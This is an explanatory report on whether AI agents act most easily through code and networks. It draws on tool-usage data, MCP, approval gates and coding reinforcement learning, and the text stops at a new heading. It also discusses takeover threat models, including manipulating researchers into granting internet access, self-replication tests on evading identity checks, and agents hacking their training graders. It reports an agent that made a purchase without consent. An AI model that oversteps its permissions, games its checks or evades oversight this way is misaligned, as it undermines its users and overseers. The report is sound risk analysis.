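# The argument that AI agents are native to software and networks

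## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Many arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) include the claim that code and networks are an AI system's easiest route to influence. The reasoning is that the system runs on computers, takes in and puts out data, and usually has no body, so it would need people or machines to affect physical objects. The claim covers only where an AI system would act, not whether it would develop harmful aims or how a contest between such a system and its human opponents would end.

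Two ordinary requests show the contrast behind the claim. In the first, a user asks an AI system to move a file from one folder to another. The system is built around a language model, a program trained to continue text, which its developers have connected to a computer's command line. The model outputs a line of text that names the file and the new folder. Other software runs that line as a command to move the file, then sends a confirmation or an error message back to the model as more text. If the new folder doesn't exist, the model can output a command to create it and try again. The job takes a few seconds, and nobody else has to agree to it.

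Now suppose the user asks the same system to move a parcel across town. The system can't lift a box by producing text. If it has a web browser and a way to pay, it can fill in a courier's booking form, but the rest depends on others. The firm has to accept the booking, someone in the office has to hand over the parcel, and the driver may arrive late or refuse a box without a label. The system learns of the delivery from a tracking page, which is updated when a person scans a barcode, and it has few ways to check whether the update is true.

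### Agents and their affordances

The system in both requests is an *AI agent*, an AI model that runs in a loop where it chooses actions, software carries them out, and the results return to the model. A *tool call* is text output by the model that the surrounding software reads as a command and executes. Tool calls are most of the difference between a chatbot that explains how to move a file and an agent that moves it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI might cause a catastrophe, makes the point in terms of resources: an external service can execute an operation that the model could otherwise only describe, without changing the model's parameters, the numbers set by training.

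What an agent can do thus depends on its surroundings as well as on the model. Writers on AI describe this with the term *affordance*, borrowed from the psychology of perception. James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), used it for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. Affordances are relative to the animal's body. A five-inch cube affords grasping to a human hand, but a ten-inch cube does not unless it has a handle. Affordances can also depend on institutions. Gibson wrote that a postbox affords the mailing of letters to a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system, and it does so whether or not anyone has a letter to send that day. An agent at a command line can act on a file directly, but to move a parcel it needs something like a courier's online booking form, which other people built and which works only as long as there is a courier firm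 behind it.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) adopts the term "affordance" for auditing AI systems. It defines a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that its environment offers, such as internet access, and distinguishes these from what the system is able to do. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances from its current position. For a model that has the skill to browse the web but no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but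 with a browser it could find an online calculator, which makes the sum reachable. The parcel is in much the same position, because the agent cannot carry it but can reach someone who can.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes affordances, the technical access a system has, from permissions, the authorisations under which it may use its capabilities. A system may have enough access to a social media site to read posts but lack permission to publish any. It also cannot use a permission to publish if it has no access to the site.

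In this report, an *affordance* is an action that a system's surroundings and permissions make available to it, whether or not it has the skill to use it well. Permissions count only if something enforces them. Stix and colleagues mention a case in which a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through a web browser, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the goods without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before doing anything irreversible. The purchase was an affordance because nothing outside the model blocked the payment. Training and instructions affect what an agent tends to do with its affordances, but removing one requires an external restriction, such as a withheld password, a spending limit at the bank, or a person who has to click "approve".

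*Misaligned AI* means an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Some writers reserve the phrase for the extreme case in which AI systems disempower humanity, but this report uses the broader definition because the question of where an agent can act is the same for small unintended aims as for large ones. One unwanted purchase does not show that a system is misaligned, since the system may have misunderstood what the user meant.

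### The argument in numbered form

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The actions first open to an AI agent are digital (the *access premise*).
2. AI systems are better at acting through software than at acting on the physical world (the *skill premise*).
3. Physical effects need intermediaries, who add cost, delay and chances of refusal (the *mediation premise*).
4. So code and networks are a misaligned AI agent's easiest route to influence.

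*Influence* here means any effect on what people, firms and governments do or can do. An *intermediary* is a person, firm or machine that such an effect depends on.

The access premise concerns affordances, which depend on how people set agents up. It would be false of an agent whose developers gave it a robot arm and no network connection. The skill premise concerns capabilities, and it can be true or false independently of the access premise. Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and available affordances as independent dimensions, since a clumsy model may control excellent machinery and a model that programs very well may run on a computer with no connection to anything. A common measure of skill is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a time horizon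 of one hour on software tasks succeeds about half the time at programming jobs that take a good programmer an hour. To test the skill premise, one would want similar figures for physical work as well.

The mediation premise rests on a fact about people that Gibson also noted. He thought other people offer the richest affordances of all, but differ from ordinary objects because they start their own movements and respond to what one does to them. Unlike a file, a courier has a price and a schedule, and may be suspicious. For a misaligned agent, the suspicion matters most, because an intermediary who learned of its aim might stop helping and tell somebody.

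Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only with a further assumption. Moving a file into an archive folder influences nobody. A digital action has influence only when a person or machine acts on the changed data, as when a clerk pays an altered invoice or a pump runs at an altered setting. The argument must therefore assume that changes to data and software are often sufficient to move people and things, and that the people at the end of a digital route do not bring back the cost, delay and refusal that the mediation premise attributes to physical routes. For example, a clerk who phones the supplier before paying can delay or refuse the payment, just as a courier can delay or refuse a delivery.

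"Easiest" is also ambiguous, because the route that takes the least money may not be the fastest or the least likely to be refused. An agent with a payment card might have a box delivered by evening, while breaking into a well-defended network could take weeks and fail. Digital routes can be easier on the whole and still have many exceptions, and an agent with one particular aim may be facing one of them.

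### Two distinctions, four kinds of action

Discussions of the claim often confuse two distinctions. The first is between *digital* actions, which are intended to change data or software, and *physical* actions, which are intended to change objects or bodies. The definitions have to mention the intended result because every digital action also moves electric charge in a chip, and nearly every physical delivery also creates data. The second distinction is between *direct* actions, which an agent can complete with what it already controls, and *mediated* actions, which depend on a person's choice or on a machine that the agent does not yet control.

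Whether an action is digital or physical is separate from whether it is direct or mediated. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of action, each with ordinary examples. The two can look like a single distinction because the file example is both digital and direct, while the parcel example is both physical and mediated.

| | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Running a script | Asking a project's maintainer to accept a change |
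| Physical | Commanding a connected lab instrument | Hiring a courier |

Running a script, a short file of commands, is like moving a file. Maintainers are the one or few people who decide which changes go into a shared software project, where anyone may propose a change to the code. An agent might write a change in minutes, but a maintainer may read it closely, ask for a rewrite, or leave it unopened for months. The agent's action is still mediated by a person, even though everything exchanged is data.

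An agent's access to networks can itself be mediated in this way. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only link to the outside is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. They suggest that a capable enough system might manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, in which case it would first reach the network through a person. They also count a monitor and the people looking at it among a system's physical interfaces, which fairly describes how most mediated actions begin.

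The lab instrument is the opposite case. Suppose a laboratory has a machine that pipettes liquids, and its control software accepts commands over the local network. If the laboratory has given an agent the password, the agent can move liquid between tubes with a tool call, and no human needs to decide anything at that moment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which grades agents by their causal impact, distinguishes agents whose physical effects require a human to interpret the output, make a decision or act on it from agents that handle tangible objects through their own mechanisms without human mediation. This distinction separates the courier from the instrument in the physical row of the table. The maintainer example shows a similar division in the digital row.

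The claim about code and networks is that an agent's actions fall mostly into two of the table's four cells, the script and the courier. In the script, the agent acts directly on data, and in the courier, it gets a physical result through a person. The claim is weakest where many actions fall into the other two cells, either because valuable digital actions need a human's consent or because many machines already take an agent's commands.

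How full those cells are depends heavily on what people connect. If a delivery company makes an agent its dispatcher, the agent becomes an *embedded AI*, meaning an AI system to which people have given a standing role in a firm, workflow or machine. It probably also has *delegated authority*, which is permission, given in advance, to commit an organisation's money, staff or equipment. To move a parcel, the agent assigns a driver. The driver is still an intermediary and can refuse, but refusing now means disobeying an employer's system, and most drivers will go. If the company later buys warehouse robots that obey the dispatcher, moving a parcel across the building becomes a direct physical action, even though the model and its skill haven't changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that operators may widen a system's role over time, and that some deployments let the system obtain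 further help or resources, so the initial restrictions are incomplete evidence of later limits. The paper adds that more resources need not mean more harmful influence, since they may be irrelevant to the task, and some of them improve monitoring and recovery.

### Who makes the claim

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, stated the access premise starkly in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes an AI system that can do more or less the same intellectual tasks as a human. It has no body, but it can do anything a human working remotely from a computer could do. He asks the reader to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as the people on Earth and growing fast, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. If that would be alarming, he argues, a large population of AI systems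 without bodies should be alarming too.

The comparison depends heavily on the size of the population. Drawing on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, a workforce equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. His comparison supports the view that the internet could be enough for a sufficiently large and able group, but it doesn't show that the internet would be the easiest route, because he gives the people on the other planet no alternative. By default, he expects people to build real AI systems into the whole economy rather than confine them to the internet, perhaps giving them direct control of robots and weapons, though he thinks the danger would remain even without this.

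Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view of remote work in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In response to the question *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they write that being on a computer with an internet connection "isn't much of a limitation". They say an AI system that can use the internet directly can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from their own computer, and they list several ways it could then affect the physical world, including through hired helpers and robots.

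Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the same kind of system from a developer's side in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). His "powerful AI" is a future model more able than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It has every interface available to a person working virtually, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It has no physical embodiment, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It can also order materials, direct experiments and give directions to humans through its virtual interface, so the description covers all four cells of the table. Amodei writes that the model would think and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but that the response time of the physical world might limit it, which is a version of the delay in the mediation premise. He adds that the software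 it interacts with might limit it too, so on his account the delay is not limited to physical work.

Lohn (2025) makes a narrower version of the claim in a policy research paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. He calls the cyber domain "intrinsically digital", with a tight feedback loop between training an AI system and using it there, and concludes that some of AI's earliest and largest effects may occur in this domain. This supports the skill premise, but it supports the conclusion about misaligned agents only indirectly, because Lohn's attackers and defenders are human actors who use AI, such as states, criminals and companies. He also addresses the gap between changing data and having influence, writing that cyberattacks are not usually as directly disastrous as nuclear war or the development of pathogens, but can in principle lead to disasters in almost every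 other domain.

The claim that AI agents are native to software and networks is different from the claim that an AI system without a body is harmless, which Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Amodei all reject. Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to his worry that such systems could take over the world, but replies that they could take control of existing robotic infrastructure, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the building of more. He also doubts that effective control requires physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the picture of an AI system stuck in a box to a failure of imagination. Karnofsky grants that people's ability to switch off the servers would make it harder for AI systems to disempower humanity, but expects a large population of them to find some way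 around it.

The comforting claim that a bodiless AI system is harmless needs a much stronger premise about intermediaries than the numbered argument does. Code is the easier route if couriers merely charge money, take time and sometimes refuse. But for the system to be harmless, couriers and other intermediaries would have to refuse nearly always, and nobody could have connected a dangerous machine to the network. One can therefore consistently accept the numbered argument and reject the comforting claim.

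The replies do make the numbered argument somewhat harder to defend, though. The more readily people will do physical work for an AI system that pays or persuades them, the smaller the advantage of code and networks over hiring someone. Anyone who holds both that digital routes are the easiest and that an AI's lack of a body offers little protection must also hold that human intermediaries are a real obstacle, but one that an agent can often get past. That may well be true of couriers but not of the people who control access to a biology laboratory.

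## What an AI agent can do online without help

The first reason to accept the access premise is that a language model can act only by producing text that another program carries out. It can therefore act on data and software more directly than on a box in a warehouse. But what an agent can do depends on how people set it up, so the premise also needs evidence about what they have connected it to.

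### The loop, step by step

Before an agent does anything, the software around the model adds a list of tools to the model's input. Each entry gives a tool's name, a short description and the details it needs. An example tool call in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes names the tool, `search`, and the search term, `otters`. The software passes the call to a program that performs the search, then adds the results to the model's input as text. The model responds to this longer input and may call another tool. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, or when a person or the software stops it.

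A command line suits this loop because programmers built it for typed commands and printed replies. An agent can search ten thousand files with one command, and if the command contains a mistake, the error message often shows what it is. An *application programming interface* (API), a set of requests that a program accepts from other programs, works in much the same way. The sender specifies an operation and its details, and the reply contains little besides the data.

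A screen suits an agent less well than an API does, because it is designed for human eyes. The surrounding software takes a picture of the screen, the model works out where the right button is and outputs its position, and the software clicks there and takes another picture. Filling in one form can take many rounds, while an API might need a single request. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, web browsing also uses far more text than an API call, because most of a page is irrelevant to the task. People still give agents browsers because many services have no usable API. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that most models completed more tasks and needed fewer steps when they could also call tools directly.

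### A common standard for tools

The direct tools in that benchmark used the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to other software. Anthropic released it in November 2024. According to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026), the company donated it about a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, a consortium backed by Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology firms.

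A company that wants agents to use its calendar service writes a small program, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which lists the available tools and carries out agents' requests. Any agent that supports the protocol can then use the calendar without a custom connection. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers reported that its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Automated systems download such packages repeatedly, so the number of agents behind that figure is unknown.

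Someone still has to give an AI agent access. For example, according to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files only if the user enables a tool for that purpose, gives it a browser and the login details, or lets it run code and supplies an access token.

### What developers have connected

Many developers publish their MCP servers openly. Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used these servers to study which actions are available to agents. The study covers servers from November 2024 to February 2026 on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and Smithery, an MCP server registry. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 were genuine servers with clearly described tools, and these contained 177,436 tools.

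A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted each tool into one of three kinds. *Perception* tools read data, for example by searching for event tickets. *Reasoning* tools calculate, analyse or plan. *Action* tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people each sorted a sample of 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

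The model also matched each tool to the closest task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools. Stein estimated use from download counts in two public package registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers. Servers mainly for software and IT work received 90% of those downloads. By comparison, about 1.8% of the world's workers have computer and mathematical occupations.

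Over the sixteen months, action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65%. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's blog summary of the same study, puts the same starting share at 24% in a chart caption. The blog probably used an earlier version of the data, since some of its other numbers also differ slightly from the paper's and several stop a month earlier. With either starting figure, the share rose by about 40 percentage points.

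Measuring use by downloads makes a larger difference. Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, and about half could only read data. Stein attributes the rise in downloads mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. In one of the two registries, the top 1% of servers received 79% of the downloads, so a few popular packages could account for much of the trend. Stein also had to count each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, although someone may install a file server only to read files.

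Because browser tools are popular, a list of tools also understates what agents can attempt. A tool that transfers one cryptocurrency has one obvious use, while an agent with a browser can try almost anything a person can do on a website, including ordering goods and hiring people.

Stein classifies tools that act on physical things, such as robotic arms and laboratory equipment, as "physical extensions". The occupations that the model matched to the tools give a rough idea of how rare physical extensions are.

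| Occupation group | Servers | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 11,652 | 116,053 |
| Production | 79 | 686 |
| Transportation and material moving | 57 | 421 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 8 | 268 |
| Construction and extraction | 8 | 89 |

The four manual groups together have 1,464 tools, about 0.8% of the total, and each received less than 1% of downloads. Even these figures probably overstate how much agents can do physically, because a tool for a manual occupation may not move anything. Food preparation and serving has 1,174 tools in the same data, and most of them presumably deal with recipes, menus and orders. The figures can also understate what agents can do physically, because a tool that controls a laboratory instrument would probably count under science.

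### A larger count, and a record of use

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, uses a larger collection of 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, gathered from seven public directories in May 2026. Stein had matched each tool to the nearest occupational task. Cohere applied a stricter test, using a language model to judge whether each tool could carry out the whole task, and only 2.6% passed. Most of those were for computing, as in Stein's data, and 419 of 923 US occupations had no tools. Cohere concludes that specialised work is harder to automate when it is physical or interpersonal than when people already do it through software.

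Agents can do more than the 2.6% figure might suggest, because most of the remaining tools that Cohere could group as work did part of a recognised task or combined parts of several. An agent that moves one file has not completed an occupational task, but it has acted, and a long series of such actions may add up to something important. The access premise requires only that agents can take these small actions.

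Both counts record what developers have made available. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined what agents do, using 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of these calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

Anthropic's figure is far below the 90% in Stein's download data. The download figure is probably higher in part because developers are the people most likely to install packages from public registries. Stein found an IT share of about 80% on Smithery, which also counts the use of servers on remote machines. Anthropic's figure may still overstate software's share of agents, because a coding agent can make a great many calls in one job.

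Physical work appears in Anthropic's data. One group of tool calls concerned moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the calls in such groups had real effects or belonged to simulations.

Public tool counts leave out many tools, including those on MCP servers that companies build for their own systems and never publish. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that these internal servers get more use than public ones. Some sellers also have large catalogues of their own. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* cites the automation company Zapier, which advertises 30,000 tools across 7,000 services.

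Cohere thinks the unpublished servers plausibly lean towards back-office work, which would leave the digital share high. But a company that lets an agent control its warehouse equipment has little reason to publish the connection on GitHub, so the counts could also be missing physical tools. Agents may also write their own tools as needed, and those would leave no public trace. Stein found signs of AI help in 62% of the servers first published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

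None of these gaps looks big enough to reverse the balance between digital and physical tools, but they make the exact percentages unreliable and leave it unclear how fast the physical share is growing inside companies.

### Accounts, identity checks and approvals

One objection to the access premise is that a tool's existence doesn't mean an agent can use it. Much of the online world requires an account, a password, proof of identity, a payment or a person's approval. If the most useful digital actions have requirements like these, as when a code change must wait for a maintainer, an agent with a command line can do only a small range of things on its own.

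Anthropic has some evidence of how often agents need a person to give them access or approval. When its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work on its own, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access and 11% were to get approval before an action. In Anthropic's API data, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. The 73% is an upper bound, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they didn't. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

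Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can respond to a tool call by asking for more input, such as the user's confirmation, and wait for the answer before going ahead. In the release notes, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says this will let its tools check with the user before they create a project that costs money or run a query that deletes data. Each request also carries the tool's name in a header, which a company's gateway can read to refuse or limit calls to that tool. Such a limit may hold an agent to ten requests a minute when it could send a thousand.

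Websites can also turn agents away. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Anthropic documents the labels that identify web traffic from Claude, and its usage policy forbids using Claude to impersonate a human. A site can block traffic that carries these labels, but this works only against software that sends an accurate label, and Anthropic publishes no fixed network addresses that a site could check instead.

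The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from 2025, tested whether agents can get past some of these barriers unaided. The institute wanted to measure how close AI systems were to copying themselves across the internet, which would require accounts, money and computing resources. Where possible, the tests used simulated versions of outside services. Models did well with clearly defined interfaces, such as the websites of cloud computing providers, and could handle cryptocurrency transactions. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed a simple "know your customer" check, which banks use to verify new customers' identities. The institute inferred that models would face significant barriers in traditional finance "without human enablers".

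In a later report on trends, the UK AI Security Institute gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The institute still considered success unlikely in real-world conditions. Those results are more than a year old, and the institute expected the identity check especially to become easier for models. The early failures are therefore weak evidence about what agents can do in late 2026, but better evidence about the kind of obstacle they face. A bank that asks for identification wants a particular person to be responsible for the account, and an agent cannot provide one unless someone volunteers or it deceives the bank.

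### Logins and wallets for agents

However, an agent doesn't have to obtain an account by itself if somebody gives it one. While a courier has to agree to each delivery, a person who hands over a password has to agree only once. The agent can then directly take any action the account allows, until someone changes the password or closes the account.

Users give blanket approval in a similar way. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching it. They had moved from giving permission beforehand to stepping in afterwards, which suits code better than payments because users can test code and undo changes to it.

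Agents increasingly have ways to pay, too. Stein counted 47 public MCP servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Some go through a payment company such as Stripe or PayPal, which may hold up a suspicious transaction. Others control a cryptocurrency wallet directly. The UK AI Security Institute notes that these are especially common and that their transactions may be irreversible. An agent with such a wallet can pay without a bank or its identity check, but it still needs a seller who accepts the currency.

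Developers are also building ways for agents to identify themselves. Cohere found that a substantial share of public tools exist to run agents, including tools that register agents and handle identity between them. The July 2026 version of MCP came with an extension that lets companies manage authorisation centrally. That version also ties login credentials to the service that issued them, so software can't present them to a different one.

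It is hard to tell how far this has gone in practice. A count of payment servers doesn't show how many agents hold wallets or what they spend. Anthropic found a group of tool calls to trade cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, but couldn't establish that the trades went through. Only 0.8% of the calls in its sample appeared irreversible.

The objection narrows the access premise but doesn't refute it. An agent starts with the access its users or their employer have given it, which so far has been to data and software far more often than to machinery. This matters for a misaligned agent because whoever issues a login or a wallet can also limit it, log its use and cancel it. The agent could act at once within those limits, but to go beyond them it would need a credential that nobody meant it to have, or a person willing to supply one.

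## Why AI systems became skilled at software first

An agent that couldn't program would get little use out of a command line. The idea that AI systems understand software because they are software themselves is mostly wrong. If it were right, every future system would be skilled at software, whatever its developers did. But an early version of this explanation contained a better idea.

### A sense for code

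Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, compared programming with seeing. If you tip a chess pawn slightly, the signal from every receptor in your eye may change, yet you see the same pawn because your visual system does a lot of processing before you start to think. People have no such system for code, so they have to reason about what a program will do, with help from compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI system could have a sense for code, which he called a "codic cortex" by analogy with the visual cortex.

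Yudkowsky's example was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program can compute it by calling itself on smaller numbers, and another by running a loop that keeps the last two numbers and adds them. The two programs look quite different, but a mind with a sense for code would perceive them as "the same piece of code", much as people recognize the same pawn from two angles. Yudkowsky thought that such a mind might program better than people do even if its general intelligence was fairly primitive.

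Programmers who later tried to work out what such a sense would compute had trouble because vision works by discarding detail, and small details matter in code. A person can see a wall without knowing the position of every grain of plaster, but one wrong character in a program can make it crash or let in an intruder. A sense that labels a block of code "finds prime numbers" may discard the detail that makes the code count 1 as a prime. Such a sense would also have a mathematical limit, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof also applies to AI systems that run on computers.

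Yudkowsky warned that a sense for code that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be badly designed, since human vision also works only on the kinds of scenes people encounter. A more modest target is code written for other people to read, with named functions that each do one job. A sense for such code would supply good guesses, but something else would have to catch the wrong ones.

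### Why being made of software is not enough

Yudkowsky proposed that programmers design this sense into an AI system, and didn't claim that the system would have it automatically. He ranked it as the hardest of three senses they might try first, after one for simulated billiard balls and one for a Go board. He also rejected the idea that a system must understand what it is made of. A real AI, he wrote, is no more a computer program "than a human is a cell". Although people are made of cells, medical students spend years learning what cells do.

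Language models have the same gap. The code that runs a model is ordinary software, but the model's abilities depend on its billions of parameters. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls the strategies a model learns in training "inscrutable" even to the model's developers. The model doesn't receive its parameters as input. An agent with permission to open the file that stores them would find a table of numbers and would have to study it from outside, as researchers do.

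Anthropic's researchers traced how its model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but developed its own way of doing them.

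Other researchers have changed a model's internal activity and tested whether it could detect the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern for a known concept to the activity of several Claude models. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he added the pattern at the right place and strength. He calls the ability "highly unreliable".

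Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even such successes show introspection. They included trials in which they pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without tampering with its internal activity. Four models often reported tampering in these trials too, so they may have been detecting something unusual rather than the tampering itself.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports over 78,000 measurements on eight fairly small models. None of the models could distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones better than chance, although a simple statistical classifier could do so from their internal activity, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model given extra training in reporting such changes did so nearly perfectly.

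*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence on models' access to their own inner states as mixed, and larger models may do better than those in Ferrara's tests. But better introspection would do little to support the explanation that AI systems are good at software because they are made of it. Even a perfect ability to report its own activity would give a model no information about a bank's payroll system. Ferrara's results suggest that even a skill that concerns the model itself may have to come from training.

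### What programming offers to training

Language models learn to program in two main stages. In the first, they learn to predict text, including large amounts of public code. Sites such as GitHub store finished programs together with bug reports, the changes that fixed the bugs, and tests that show whether the fixes work. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, comes from such records. Each task combines a problem report, a copy of the project, and its developers' fix.

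Physical work leaves no comparable public record. Many videos show people repairing sinks, but they don't record how hard the plumber turned the wrench or how the joint felt just before it leaked.

The second stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that succeeded more likely. This requires a way to score each attempt, and for code a very short program can do the scoring. An example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs tests on the model's code and returns 1 if they pass, or 0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds.

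Developers can also manufacture the tasks. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset whose makers used language models to put bugs into working projects, creating 50,000 tasks from only 128 projects. Cybersecurity has a similar advantage. Lohn notes that useful training data there can come from normal operations, planned experiments, or systems that practise against themselves.

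### Reinforcement learning on one task

Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever a user sets a yearly reminder for 29 February. The training software copies the project into a *sandbox*, a workspace where commands can't affect anything outside, and gives the model the bug report. The model outputs a command to search for the code that handles reminders, and the sandbox returns the names of three files. The model opens one, finds a line that adds a year to the date without checking that the new date exists, and outputs a command to change it. The model may run its own tests before submitting the fix. The training software then runs the project's tests and records a 1 if they pass or a 0 if they fail.

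One attempt says little about which of the model's choices helped, so the software runs the task several times from the same starting point. The model's outputs vary at random, and the attempts therefore differ. Suppose that two out of eight pass. In one common method, the software subtracts the average score of the group, here 0.25, from each attempt's score:

advantage = score − average score of the group

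Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failing attempt gets −0.25. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the outputs in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. Nobody has to explain what was wrong with the date. Over many thousands of attempts at different tasks, the model more frequently shows behaviors that often lead to a pass, such as reproducing a crash before editing anything.

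If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a failed attempt to train a model on SWE-bench. It failed partly because success was so rare and attempts that came close earned no credit. The model must therefore already succeed sometimes for an automatic check to be useful, which is one reason the first stage of training matters so much.

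The check can also reward the wrong thing. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that agents took shortcuts that exposed grading information, and that faults in the sandbox made the score independent of what the agent did. The system now hides the project's history during an attempt and controls network access from a program that the agent can't modify. Even a sound test suite measures only what its tests cover. A model trained this way becomes good at passing tests, but a maintainer may still reject its code because nobody would be able to understand it a year later.

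### Trials per day

Yuan and colleagues used a single server with eight graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. They trained on 16 tasks at a time with eight attempts at each, so 128 sandboxes ran in parallel. In their lightweight version of the sandbox, preparing the workspace took about 24 seconds, and the average attempt took between 4.2 and 4.9 minutes, depending on the model.

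The table compares this server with robot arms that learn a task such as packing a box. The software column rounds the time per attempt up to five minutes and assumes that a new attempt starts as soon as another ends. It doesn't count the pauses to update the model, and these could lower the total considerably. The robot columns assume, without measurements, that an attempt also takes five minutes, that a person needs one more minute to put everything back, and that an arm can run for 20 hours a day.

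| | One server | One robot arm | 128 robot arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at once | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| Minutes per attempt, with reset | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Hours of use per day | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per day | 36,864 | 200 | 25,600 |

One full training run in Yuan and colleagues' experiment used 1,600 tasks with eight attempts each, or 12,800 attempts. At the rates in the table, these would take the server a little over eight hours and the single arm 64 days. The run modestly raised one small model's score on 500 tasks from SWE-bench, from 7.0% to 11.8%. Developers who want a model that programs much better need far more attempts.

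Under these assumptions, an arm is hardly slower than a sandbox at a single attempt, and 128 arms come fairly close to the server's total. But arms are much harder to duplicate and reset. A sandbox takes up about 100 megabytes of storage, and resetting one means deleting a folder and unpacking a new copy. The arms need floor space, boxes and spare parts, and their 25,600 resets would take people about 427 hours of work every day. The software reset also restores the starting state exactly, which a person can't do when putting a box back by hand.

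Larger developers can easily multiply the software figure. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a system that lets one training job request up to 32,000 sandboxes. At five minutes per attempt, even 10,000 sandboxes would allow 2.88 million attempts a day, if the developer had enough computing power to run the model in all of them.

The robot figures depend heavily on how long the task takes. If an arm needs 30 seconds to pick up a block, including an automatic reset, it can make 2,400 attempts in a 20-hour day. Robots can therefore learn some short movements by trial and error without a simulator. Long jobs with expensive materials, such as wiring a house, are much harder to practise this way.

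### Where else skill should appear

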